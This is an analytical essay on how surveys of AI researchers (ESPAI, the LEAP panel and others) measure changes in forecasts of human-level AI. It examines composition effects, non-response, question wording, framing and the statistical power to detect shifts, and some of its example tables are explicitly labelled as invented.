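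Investment is particularly hard to separate from performance. In the 2023 survey, researchers estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. They thought all the inputs had mattered, including funding and training data, and that the falling cost of computing had mattered most. Many answered exactly 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. Still, a researcher with these views might have forecast an earlier date for HLMI in 2023 because companies were about to spend far more on AI, and not because GPT-4 had performed better than expected. Recent performance would then have affected the forecast only indirectly, by influencing investors.

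Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, researchers apparently changed their view of when HLMI would arrive but not of what would follow it. In both years, the typical respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession also stayed the same, at 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty years. This is some evidence against a general wave of excitement, which should have changed these answers as well as the dates, though medians of rounded answers can stay the same while many individuals change theirs.

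Researchers' attitudes may have shifted more in the following year. Portfolio reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The forecast date for HLMI moved by only five years in that period, so concern about AI did not simply rise together with expectations of HLMI's arrival.

The fourth survey may allow a better test than comparing surveys from different years. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, the month AI Impacts collected the answers. If enough researchers replied after the announcement, AI Impacts could compare their forecast dates for HLMI with those given a week or two earlier. AI Digest's survey allows a similar comparison for forecasts of benchmark scores. Late respondents might differ from early ones in other ways, so the fairest comparison would use the 2023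 survey to estimate how much the two groups' dates normally differ.

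## How a change of respondents can create or hide a change of opinion

Because ESPAI draws a new sample each time, its forecast dates mix changes of opinion with composition effects. If the respondents fall into two groups, A and B, the change in their average date splits exactly into these two parts:

change in average = [w × ΔA + (1 − w) × ΔB] + Δw × (A − B)

A and B are the groups' average dates, w is group A's share of the respondents, and Δ means the change between surveys. Symbols without Δ are averages over the two surveys. The square bracket contains the changes of opinion. The last term is the composition effect, the change in group A's share multiplied by the gap between the groups.

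The figures in this table are invented.

| | Company researchers expect HLMI by | University researchers expect HLMI by | Company share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 2040 | 2060 | 50% | 2050 |
| Second survey, if nobody changes their mind | 2040 | 2060 | 70% | 2046 |
| Second survey, if everyone moves four years earlier | 2036 | 2056 | 30% | 2050 |

In the second row, the average moves four years earlier, although every researcher gives the same date as before. In the third row, every researcher has responded to recent progress, but the average stays at 2050 because more university researchers answered. The composition effect is four years in both rows, because the share changes by 20 percentage points and the groups' dates are 20 years apart.

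The split only accounts for differences between groups that the survey records. If the company researchers who answer the second survey happen to be more optimistic than those who answered the first, the formula counts the difference as a change of opinion. Surveys that question the same people again avoid most of this problem.

### The venues added in 2023

The largest deliberate change in ESPAI's sample came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. In 2022 the organisers invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they invited everyone they could reach from those two conferences, three others (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics, according to AI Impacts, so their authors could well have had different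 expectations.

Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the added venues, and found that their dates for HLMI differed by only about a quarter of a year. The second group made up 42% of the sample, so adding them moved the average by 0.42 × 0.25 years, or a little over a month. Grace and colleagues do not say which group gave the earlier date, but the effect is too small to matter much in either direction.

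The two groups' average dates for full automation of labor differed by about six years, which would move the overall average by two or three years, whereas that date had moved 48 years earlier since 2022. On 30 of the 32 tasks that both surveys covered, the two groups' forecasts were less than seven months apart. The largest gap was 4.5 years, for beating professional testers at every Atari game. That gap may be due to chance, since only about 250 people made forecasts for each task.

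This comparison rules out the added venues as the cause of the 13-year shift, but it can't show whether the NeurIPS and ICML authors who answered in 2023 resembled those who answered in 2022.

### Where researchers studied

Forecasts differ much more by where respondents studied than by where they publish. In 2023, respondents who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Grace and colleagues found that Asian-educated researchers also gave significantly earlier dates than North American-educated researchers in 2016 and 2022.

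If the Asian-educated share of respondents rose by ten percentage points, a simple average would move about 1.1 years earlier, less than a tenth of the 13-year shift. Even if the share rose from zero to 100%, the average would move only 11 years earlier.

The figure of 1.1 years is approximate because ESPAI averages probabilities rather than dates, so the effect of an extra Asian-educated respondent depends on that person's whole forecast. If each group's combined forecast gives HLMI a constant yearly chance until it arrives, and the forecasts reach a 50% chance 11 years apart, ESPAI's method gives nearly the same result as a simple average of the dates. Forecasts with other shapes would give somewhat different results. The 11-year gap is also an estimate from one survey, and people who join a group may not resemble those already in it.

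Researchers in Asia also responded at only 84% of the overall rate. About 39% of the 2023 respondents who gave their region had studied in Asia. If the lower response rate applied to everyone who studied there, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for it would make the HLMI date slightly less than a year earlier. AI Impacts also concludes that the uncorrected date is too late. But an error that stays the same from survey to survey cancels out when one survey is subtracted from another, so it affects the date itself far more than the change in the date between surveys.

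### People who did not answer

ESPAI's response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Part of the last drop comes from a change in how the rate was calculated. The 2023 rate excludes email addresses that had failed, whereas Portfolio's figure for 2024 divides the 2,052 replies by all 19,874 addresses. Including the failed addresses would lower the 2023 rate to about 14%.

Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, but they leave room for error. For a simple average:

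error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

If the people who ignored the 2023 survey would have put HLMI ten years later than those who answered, the survey's date would be 8.5 years too early at its 15% response rate. At a 10% response rate, the error would be 9 years, so the fall in the response rate makes little difference by itself. A change in the gap between respondents and non-respondents would affect the comparison between surveys more. But that gap would have had to change by about 15 years in fourteen months to produce the whole 13-year shift.

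Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023, using public information on random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant connection with when people expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

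Suppose that 30% of non-respondents worked in industry. About 18% of respondents would then have worked in industry, roughly ten points below industry's share of everyone invited. If industry researchers expected HLMI ten years earlier than others, this shortage would make the survey's forecast date for HLMI about one year too late.

We can't tell from public information whether people with particular opinions avoided the survey. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, someone objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey. In reply, someone pointed out that response rates differed by at most about 1.5 times between demographic groups, and argued that opinions were unlikely to have a much stronger effect. In the invented example, if the company researchers were half of those invited but 1.5 times as likely to answer,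 they would be 60% of respondents, and the average would be 2048 instead of 2050.

The way people dropped out also suggests that opinions had a limited effect on who responded. Only 492 people, about 3% of non-respondents, opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Nearly all the other non-respondents had seen at most the emails, which described the topic as the future of AI progress. But some would have recognised the organisers or followed the links to earlier surveys, and after so much publicity more people probably did so in 2023 than in 2022.

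People who started the survey were much more likely to finish it in 2023 (95%) than in 2022 (73%). This probably did not affect the forecast HLMI date, because about 62% of respondents gave usable answers to that question in both years.

In the 2024 survey, the organisers removed 472 of the 2,052 respondents (23%) because these people had been invited by mistake. If the 2023 sample had contained a similar share of such people, and they had expected HLMI ten years later than everyone else, removing them would account for 2.3 years of the five-year change that followed. Nothing suggests that they did expect it later, but the example shows that data cleaning could matter for a change of that size.

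### Researchers at AI companies

The people who know most about recent performance may be the most likely to be missing from these surveys. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 survey think researchers at the leading AI companies probably made up too small a share of their sample, because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which the organisers take names. Organisers of other expert studies also have trouble reaching these researchers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, only 9 of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked at a leading AI company.

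Their absence matters if they see AI differently from other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were at universities. Most of the 25 expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research by itself, but those at universities were more sceptical than those at the companies that AI would then improve itself at an explosive rate.

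Suppose company researchers also respond more strongly to new results, perhaps because they use models before the public does. In another invented example, they make up 20% of a survey's respondents and expect HLMI by 2045, while everyone else expects it by 2060, so the average forecast is 2057. After a year of fast progress, the company researchers' forecast moves to 2035 and the others' to 2058. With the same mix of respondents, the average would move 3.6 years earlier. If the company researchers' share meanwhile falls to 10% because companies publish less, the average moves only 1.3 years earlier, and the change in respondents hides almost two-thirds of the change in opinion.

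This problem could get worse. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of the AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If the 17 are right, the gap between what company researchers and everyone else have seen will widen while the companies' share of published authors shrinks.

The interviews are limited evidence for this account. Field and colleagues interviewed each person once, so they could not observe who had changed their mind after seeing new results. The disagreement was about explosive growth, and two people can disagree about that while giving the same date for HLMI. Field and colleagues found ten participants through recommendations and professional contacts, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, a rate similar to ESPAI's. Perhaps, too, people who already expect fast progress choose to work at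 companies, and working there does not change anyone's expectations.

### How small a shift the surveys can detect

Even if nobody's opinion changed and every group kept its share, two random samples would give slightly different averages. For two surveys with n₁ and n₂ answers, the smallest real shift that they would detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

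The quantity s is the standard deviation of individual researchers' answers, a measure of how much they differ. If s doubles, so does the smallest detectable shift. Each survey would need four times as many respondents to halve the smallest detectable shift.

Some respondents say HLMI will never happen. Grace and colleagues entered that answer as 100 million years in the 2023 data, and one such answer would dominate a simple average. With the most extreme answers excluded, the expected wait for HLMI among people who named years for given probabilities fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). About 14 months of that is the time between the surveys, so the expected date moved about 11 years earlier.

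The width of that interval implies a standard error of 2.5 years. If half the 2022 sample received this version of the question, about 230 people answered it that year, compared with 875 in 2023. This gives an s of about 34 years, which the table uses for all the HLMI answers in each pair of surveys. The 2024 calculation is based on the assumption that the same proportion of respondents answered the question as in 2023.

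| Surveys compared | Answers about HLMI | Smallest shift likely to be detected | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 259 and 461 | 7.4 years | 1 year |
| 2022 and 2023 | 461 and 1,714 | 5.0 years | 13 years |
| 2023 and 2024 | 1,714 and about 975 | 3.8 years | 5 years |

These thresholds are rough, because ESPAI calculates its published dates from averaged probabilities and the true spread may have differed between surveys. Even so, the 2024 shift, like the larger one in 2023, is probably not just sampling noise. The apparent lack of change between 2016 and 2022 is much less certain. With a standard error of about 2.6 years, the observed one-year shift is compatible with researchers having moved their date by anything from six years earlier to four years later. They could therefore have responded noticeably to the progress of those six years without the surveys detecting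 it.

Forecasts for single tasks are noisier still. For proving publishable mathematical theorems, the confidence interval for the change in the expected wait runs from about seven years longer to seven years shorter. After allowing for the 14 months between the surveys, only one of the 32 tasks, writing a bestselling novel or story, has an interval that clearly points to an earlier date. Three have intervals that point to a later one, and chance alone would produce one or two such results in 32. The average across all the tasks is more reliable, but a large shift on a single task isn't good evidence that researchers had noticed progress on that task in particular.

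### Newcomers and people who leave

ESPAI invites people who published in the previous calendar year, so every survey gains researchers who have just started publishing and loses those who have stopped. During a boom, these two groups may differ. Someone who took up AI research because ChatGPT impressed them probably expects faster progress than someone who left the field because it had disappointed them. Recent performance would then make the average forecast date earlier by changing who works in the field, even if no established researcher had changed their mind.

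A boom could also have the opposite effect and make the average forecast date for HLMI later. It may draw in people who want a well-paid job and have no particular expectations about HLMI, while the researchers most convinced that HLMI is near move to companies that rarely publish.

Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they had data on experience for only about 200 respondents, whom they divided into four groups. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 34 years, comparing two groups of 52 people would reliably detect only a difference of about 19 years or more. If newcomers expected HLMI a decade earlier than experienced researchers, the test would probably miss the difference.

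Turnover is still a poor explanation for the change in 2023. If newcomers had replaced a third of the sample since 2022, they would need to expect HLMI 39 years earlier than the people they replaced to move a simple average by 13 years. The five-year change in 2024 would require a gap of 15 years, which is still large. But turnover could plausibly explain a few of those five years, especially combined with the lower response rate and the removal of people invited by mistake.

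## How question wording changes the size and sign of the shift

Even if the same people had answered every ESPAI survey, the change in their forecasts would depend on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. The HLMI dates alone would suggest that AI had progressed about as researchers expected, whereas the FAOL dates would suggest that it had fallen far short of their expectations.

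| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by | Gap in years | Change in the wait for HLMI | Change in the wait for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | −16% | +18% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | −37% | −35% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | −25% | −20% |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, and the others come from Grace and colleagues, who in one place also give 2138 as the 2016 date for FAOL. Using 2138 would make the first FAOL shift 26 years.

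In 2023, the FAOL forecast moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI forecast only 13, but the expected wait fell by about a third for both. We would expect this if researchers had decided that AI was progressing faster in general. The shifts in the two forecasts differ mainly in the six years before 2022.

Chance may explain part of it. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and their answers varied widely. The method used earlier for HLMI gives a standard error of about 14 years for the FAOL shift, so the true change could range from almost nothing to more than fifty years.

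The sign of the shift also depends on the probability threshold. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast of the year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2025 to 2029, while the year with a 50% chance moved slightly earlier. For FAOL, the 10% year moved from 2036 to 2050, and the 50% year also moved later. The 50% year for HLMI, which people usually quote, is the only one of these four dates that moved earlier.

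### Why two similar questions disagree

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an online summary of the results, reports that the organisers randomly assigned some participants the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. The questions themselves, rather than differences between the people asked, must therefore have caused most of the gap between FAOL and HLMI, but the questions differ in several ways at once.

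One difference between the questions is that one covers tasks and the other, FAOL, covers occupations. Researchers may picture a task as something a system does in a test, and an occupation as involving customers, colleagues and legal duties. Both questions instruct respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, but this is easy to forget. Even Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. If respondents made the same mistake, their FAOL dates would partly reflect how slowly employers and regulators change, and a better AI model would move those dates less.

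The FAOL question also comes after questions about particular occupations. Respondents first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and forecast a date for that too. In 2023, they most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. They have therefore just been thinking about the hardest occupation they can imagine when they consider all occupations, whereas HLMI respondents are not asked to think of the hardest task.

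The shift between 2022 and 2023 varied greatly across these questions. Among people who named years for given probabilities, the average wait, excluding extreme answers, fell by 38 years for FAOL and 32 years for the last occupation. It fell by 22 years for AI researchers, six for surgeons and three for retail salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers. The FAOL and last-occupation figures are very uncertain, but their similarity suggests that people may base the FAOL date on the job they have just named.

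The earlier questions could also explain why the forecast date for FAOL moved later between 2016 and 2022, as the dates for three of the four named occupations did. Thinking about driverless lorries might have reminded FAOL respondents of slow progress that HLMI respondents did not have in mind.

Finally, only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption probably can't explain the whole gap. If a researcher gives HLMI an even chance within 24 years without disruption, and the same chance each year until it arrives, dropping the assumption would move the even-chance point to 93 years, the FAOL figure for 2023, only if the researcher also saw a 46% chance of a disruption that prevented HLMI permanently. But the assumption could affect the direction of a shift. The 2022 respondents had lived through a pandemic and the start of a war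 in Ukraine. If these events made them more worried about disruption, their FAOL dates would have moved later while their HLMI dates stayed the same.

The organisers could test which explanation is right by randomly assigning participants to eight versions of the question that vary the three features separately: tasks or occupations, with or without the earlier questions, and with or without the assumption. With about 2,500 participants, as many as answered the HLMI and FAOL questions in 2023, the experiment would probably detect any feature that moved the date by 12 years or more, even if all the answers varied as much as those about FAOL.

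That would explain the gap in a single year. To find out why the two dates moved in opposite directions, the organisers would have to repeat the experiment in a later survey and compare the shifts. They could then detect a difference of about 17 years between the two versions' shifts. The HLMI and FAOL shifts differed by 29 years between 2016 and 2022, but the organisers can't run the experiment retroactively for 2016.

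### Naming years or naming probabilities

In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing put HLMI 17 years away, and those given the fixed-years framing put it 34 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a similar difference in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in which the fixed-probabilities framing shortened the predicted wait by 57%.

The later dates may partly come from the curve that the organisers fit to the answers. The fixed-years question about HLMI asks for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The other questions use 50 years instead of 40, because of an early survey mistake that the organisers kept for consistency.) If someone answers 10%, 20% and 40%, the organisers have to estimate when the probability reaches 50%, and their curve puts it more than fifty years away. If asked directly how many years that would take, the same person might well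 have said 40.

Because the framings give such different results, each survey needs the same mix of them. In 2023, a simple average with respondents split equally between the two framings gives a wait of 25.5 years. If 70% of respondents had received the fixed-probabilities framing, the average would have been 22.1 years. This difference of more than three years could be mistaken for a response to a new AI model.

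Even if the two framings start with equal numbers of answers, the mix can change when the organisers remove confused ones. For example, they discard some sets of probabilities that add up to 100%, but only in the fixed-years framing. In 2023 the final numbers were still almost equal, at 875 and 837 answers. A changed mix also can't explain why the wait got shorter that year. Even if everyone had received the fixed-years framing, the wait would have been 34 years, less than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for the two framings combined in 2022.

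The same change of opinion may also appear as a different number of years under each framing. Suppose the fixed-years wait was also twice as long as the fixed-probabilities wait in 2022, and researchers then shortened all their forecasts by 37%. The fixed-years wait would have fallen by 20 years, from 54 to 34, and the fixed-probabilities wait by 10, from 27 to 17. Comparing percentages avoids this problem, as it does for HLMI and FAOL.

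Rounding is harder to correct for. A researcher whose forecast for HLMI moves from 40 years away to 35 can write 35 in the fixed-probabilities framing. In the fixed-years framing, if the yearly chance is constant, the three probabilities rise from 16%, 29% and 50% to 18%, 33% and just under 55%. Rounded to the nearest ten, they do not change. Fixed-years answers could therefore miss small updates, then jump when enough people cross a rounding point.

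In both framings, respondents count years from the survey. Some ESPAI respondents instead typed a calendar year, such as 2033, and the organisers converted these answers. So at least some researchers think in dates. Others may have a habitual distance in mind, such as twenty years, which is easy to repeat when the answer is a number of years. If half of the respondents had to name a calendar year, the organisers could check whether counting years encourages the moving horizon that Sarma and colleagues warn about.

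### When the definition changes

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues kept the abbreviation HLMI but changed its definition for their new respondents. The new definition requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The original covers every task and also requires machines to be cheaper. The new definition sounds much easier to meet, so one would expect earlier dates.

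The new respondents gave an even chance by 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 group. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of stable expectations. But if the easier definition brought the date forward by, say, ten years, the new respondents' forecast for the original event would be twelve years later than the 2016 group's. Changing the definition can therefore hide a change of opinion, as changing the respondents can.

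One result hints that this happened. When Zhang and colleagues gave 49 people from the 2016 survey the original wording again, the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant. The new sample was also made up of different people, so the comparison can't show how much the definition mattered. Another difference may have had the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues mention the assumption of no disruption only for the 49, and without it the new respondents would have had a reason to give later dates.

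The date of 2058 for the 2016 survey also differs from the published 2061, although both come from the same answers. Zhang and colleagues combined the forecasts by taking the median of the two numbers that define each person's curve, instead of averaging everyone's probabilities. They applied the new method to the old answers as well, to avoid creating a false shift. Researchers cannot correct for a changed definition this way, because the 2016 respondents never saw the new one. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with ESPAI for this reason.

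If the survey had given half of the new respondents the old definition, the difference between the two halves' answers would have measured the effect of the wording, and the answers from the half with the old definition would have continued the series.

Small wording changes also matter in questions about risk. In 2022, AI Impacts asked one random group for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power, and another for the chance that this would happen because people failed to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. The difference may be noise, since only about 150 people answered each question. But it is as large as the rise in the general estimate from 2023 to 2024, so someone comparing different versions of the question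 across years could mistake an effect of wording for growing alarm.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Sometimes readers misunderstand what the answers measure even though the wording stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. The original version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on the first surveys, presented the average answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

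Critics pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. An expert who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, whether certain of that figure or giving a best guess, has not said how likely slow progress is. The predicted share would equal the probability if the panel were sure to be unanimous in 2030, because a 23% chance of everyone choosing "rapid" gives an expected share of 23%. If the panel is likely to be divided, an expert might predict that 23% will choose "rapid" while thinking that the scenario has almost no chance of coming first.

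In election forecasts, the size of a measured shift depends on whether forecasters estimate a vote share or a probability of winning. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate in a two-candidate election to get 48% of the vote, with a typical error of three points. The candidate then has about a 25% chance of winning. If good news raises the expected share to 52%, the chance of winning rises to about 75%. A survey of vote shares would show a change of four points, while a survey of probabilities would show a change of about fifty. Someone who mistook the shares for probabilities would conclude that the news had hardly affected the forecaster.

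The original summary also left out that experts only had to choose the best match of the three scenarios, so "slow" would be the right choice even if AI progressed more slowly than that scenario describes. Some critics thought the slow scenario already described very capable AI, though a defender of the survey read it as AI that does parts of people's jobs without replacing them. Either way, an expert who already expected slow progress and then became much more pessimistic would have no lower option to choose.

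The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report and its announcement. Both now describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The data may still be flawed, because at least one participant had also taken the question to be about probabilities. If others did the same, the average mixes two kinds of answer. If the institute repeats the question, publicity about the dispute could also change how participants read it, and their answers might shift without any news about AI.

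### Showing forecasters the current record

Survey organisers often tell respondents how a technology is performing now. This helps people who have not followed the news, but it can also change the forecast, as the suggested starting cost may have done in the 2015 wind survey. A chart of past progress could have a stronger effect, because the easiest way to answer is to continue the line. If organisers added a chart after a year of rapid progress, forecasts might move towards the trend even if respondents had learned nothing new about AI.

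ESPAI has the opposite problem for some tasks. To keep its questions identical over time, it still includes notes on the state of AI that cite research from 2015 and 2016. Respondents in 2023 read that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples to learn to recognise an object. A note on Atari games describes a system that beat professional testers on 47% of the games after hundreds of hours of play. Such notes could lead respondents to underestimate how far AI has come, which would weaken the effect of recent performance on their forecasts.

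Six of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys include notes on what AI systems could do or what they had needed in order to learn. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the average forecast wait fell by about 0.7 years for these six, compared with 1.9 years for the other 26. This is consistent with old notes keeping forecasts from shortening as much, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. The six are also mostly about games, robots and recognising objects, while many of the others involve language, where ChatGPT had just impressed people.

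Experiments with other kinds of added information have had very different results. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. But when Grace and colleagues gave half of their own respondents an extra example of AI safety research, it had no detectable effect on how much priority they thought such research deserved. People may rely more on added information when they have no idea what a reasonable number would be. If so, a chart would affect forecasts of HLMI or an obscure benchmark more than forecasts of something familiar.

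Organisers who want to know how much AI's progress has affected researchers' views should not remind respondents of that progress. To test whether people extrapolate correctly from a given record, they need to show everyone the same one.

A survey can measure how AI's current level of performance and its recent trend each affect forecasts by showing randomly assigned groups different information. One group would see no record, another only the current level, and a third the current level and a chart of the past few years. Comparing the first two groups would show how much forecasts depend on being told the current level, and comparing the second and third would show how much the charted trend adds. A fourth group could see the same figures in a table, to separate the effect of the trend from the effect of drawing it.

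### A survey that could isolate a response

To measure how researchers respond to progress between two surveys, the organisers would keep the definition, the earlier questions and any assumptions exactly the same. They would assign the framings at random both times, calculate the shift separately for each, and combine the two with fixed weights:

overall shift = ½ × (shift in fixed-years framing) + ½ × (shift in fixed-probabilities framing)

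A different mix of framings in the later survey would then make the result less precise but not bias it. The organisers could apply the formula to percentage changes in the wait, so that the framing with the longer wait does not dominate the result. If they had to update a definition or an old note, they would still give half the respondents the old version in the first survey that used the new one, and measure the shift only among people who saw the old version.

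If researchers came to expect faster AI progress, the wait they forecast should shrink by a similar percentage in both framings. A fall in only one would suggest that the format had affected how they expressed their views. With about 850 answers in each framing, as in 2023, and the spread of 34 years estimated earlier, a survey would probably detect a shift of about 4.6 years within one framing. The shifts in the two framings would have to differ by about 6.5 years for the survey to detect the difference. The five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is therefore just large enough to look for in each framing separately, but too small to show whether the shift was larger in one framing than in the other.

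## Panels, public surveys and regularly updated forecasts

A panel avoids composition effects by asking the same people again, and it needs fewer people than two separate samples to detect a given change. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of r, the standard error of the average change is:

s × √(2 × (1 − r)/n)

As before, s is the standard deviation of individual answers, and n is the number of people who answered both times. When r is 0.5, a panel of 49 people is as precise as two separate samples of 98 people each.

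### Researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the first ESPAI survey, and 84 replied. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, 49 of them gave usable forecasts of HLMI in both surveys, a little over three years apart. The definition and framing were the same both times. Their combined date for an even chance of HLMI was 14 years later in the second survey than in the first, and the most distant dates moved the most.

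| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% chance of HLMI by | 2105 | 2134 |
| Chance of HLMI by 2050 | 31% | 18% |

This is roughly what one would see if the researchers had come to expect slower progress, but almost all of the shift came from the 22 people with the fixed-years framing. In 2016 they gave HLMI an average chance of 42% within 40 years. In 2019 they gave it 25%, even though the 40-year period now ended three years later. A test of their answers gave a p-value of 0.03. Among the 27 people with the fixed-probabilities framing, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, so the median date moved about four years earlier. That group's answers showed no significant change overall (p = 0.86).

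Even if nobody had changed their mind, two tests would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one p-value that low, so the fixed-years result is borderline evidence of a real shift. Averages are even less useful in groups this small. The average wait among the 27 fell from 453 years to 125, probably because one or two people had given enormous numbers in 2016.

If answers varied as much as in the later ESPAI surveys (a standard deviation of 34 years) and the correlation between each person's two answers was 0.5, a panel of 49 would reliably detect only a shift of at least about 14 years. With a correlation of 0.8, it would detect a shift of about 9 years. The researchers could have moved their dates ten years either way without the panel showing it clearly, so the lack of a significant change doesn't mean that they ignored three years of progress.

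Their forecasts for nearer milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, also moved later in the fixed-probabilities framing (p = 0.04). However, the 2016 question was about when a milestone would be feasible, and the 2019 question was about when someone would achieve it and make it public. The 2019 condition is harder to meet, which could by itself explain the later dates.

The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues first contacted in 2019 also got the harder condition, but they gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones. Their date for the bestselling novel was almost 25 years earlier. They may have known more about the latest language models, or the returning researchers may have stayed close to their old answers, as Fuhrer found that economic forecasters do. The panel had fewer than ten pairs of forecasts for each milestone, too few to test these explanations.

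Among the new respondents, people who expected the milestones early did not tend to expect human-level AI early. If this holds more widely, impressive results on single tasks may change researchers' forecasts for similar tasks but hardly affect when they expect human-level AI.

### Experts' view of AI's impact by 2040

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is larger and is surveyed more often, once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025, and *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. So far, the panel has repeated one long-range question, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists first answered it in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

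The panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Each panelist gives a probability for each level, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

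| | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert could raise their expected level by 0.20 by moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8, or 10 points from level 7 to level 9. The average treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, which is debatable. The most likely level avoids this problem, and it also rose. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

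Changes in the answers to this question are easier to interpret than changes in estimates of how long something will take, because the target year stays at 2040 and the passage of nine months does not by itself change the answer. The rise therefore suggests that panelists saw more progress than they had expected, or came to think that the same progress would matter more.

The institute reports that 74% of people stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters in the comparison, that would be about 40 large increases and 29 large decreases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If these large changes were typically about 1.5 levels, they would add only 0.06 levels to the average. Most of the rise in the average would then have come from people who moved by one level or less.

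The average increase is nevertheless probably not due to chance. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, having 26% of them beyond one level implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. The standard error for 264 people would then be about 0.055, well below the average rise for experts and superforecasters together, which must lie between 0.20 and 0.39. This calculation can't show whether superforecasters really moved further than experts, because that comparison requires knowing how many of the 264 belonged to each group.

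Superforecasters started lower than the experts, but the gap shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. They may have responded more strongly to AI's progress. They may also have revised their forecasts partly because they saw the experts' forecasts in the panel's published results.

Taking part may have made panelists more responsive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey over the first three surveys. Someone who spends that long on AI forecasts every month probably follows the technology more closely than someone who gets an ESPAI invitation once a year.

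### An AGI date with nothing to compare it to

The institute announced these results under the title *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The results include a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but panelists first gave that date in the spring of 2026, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

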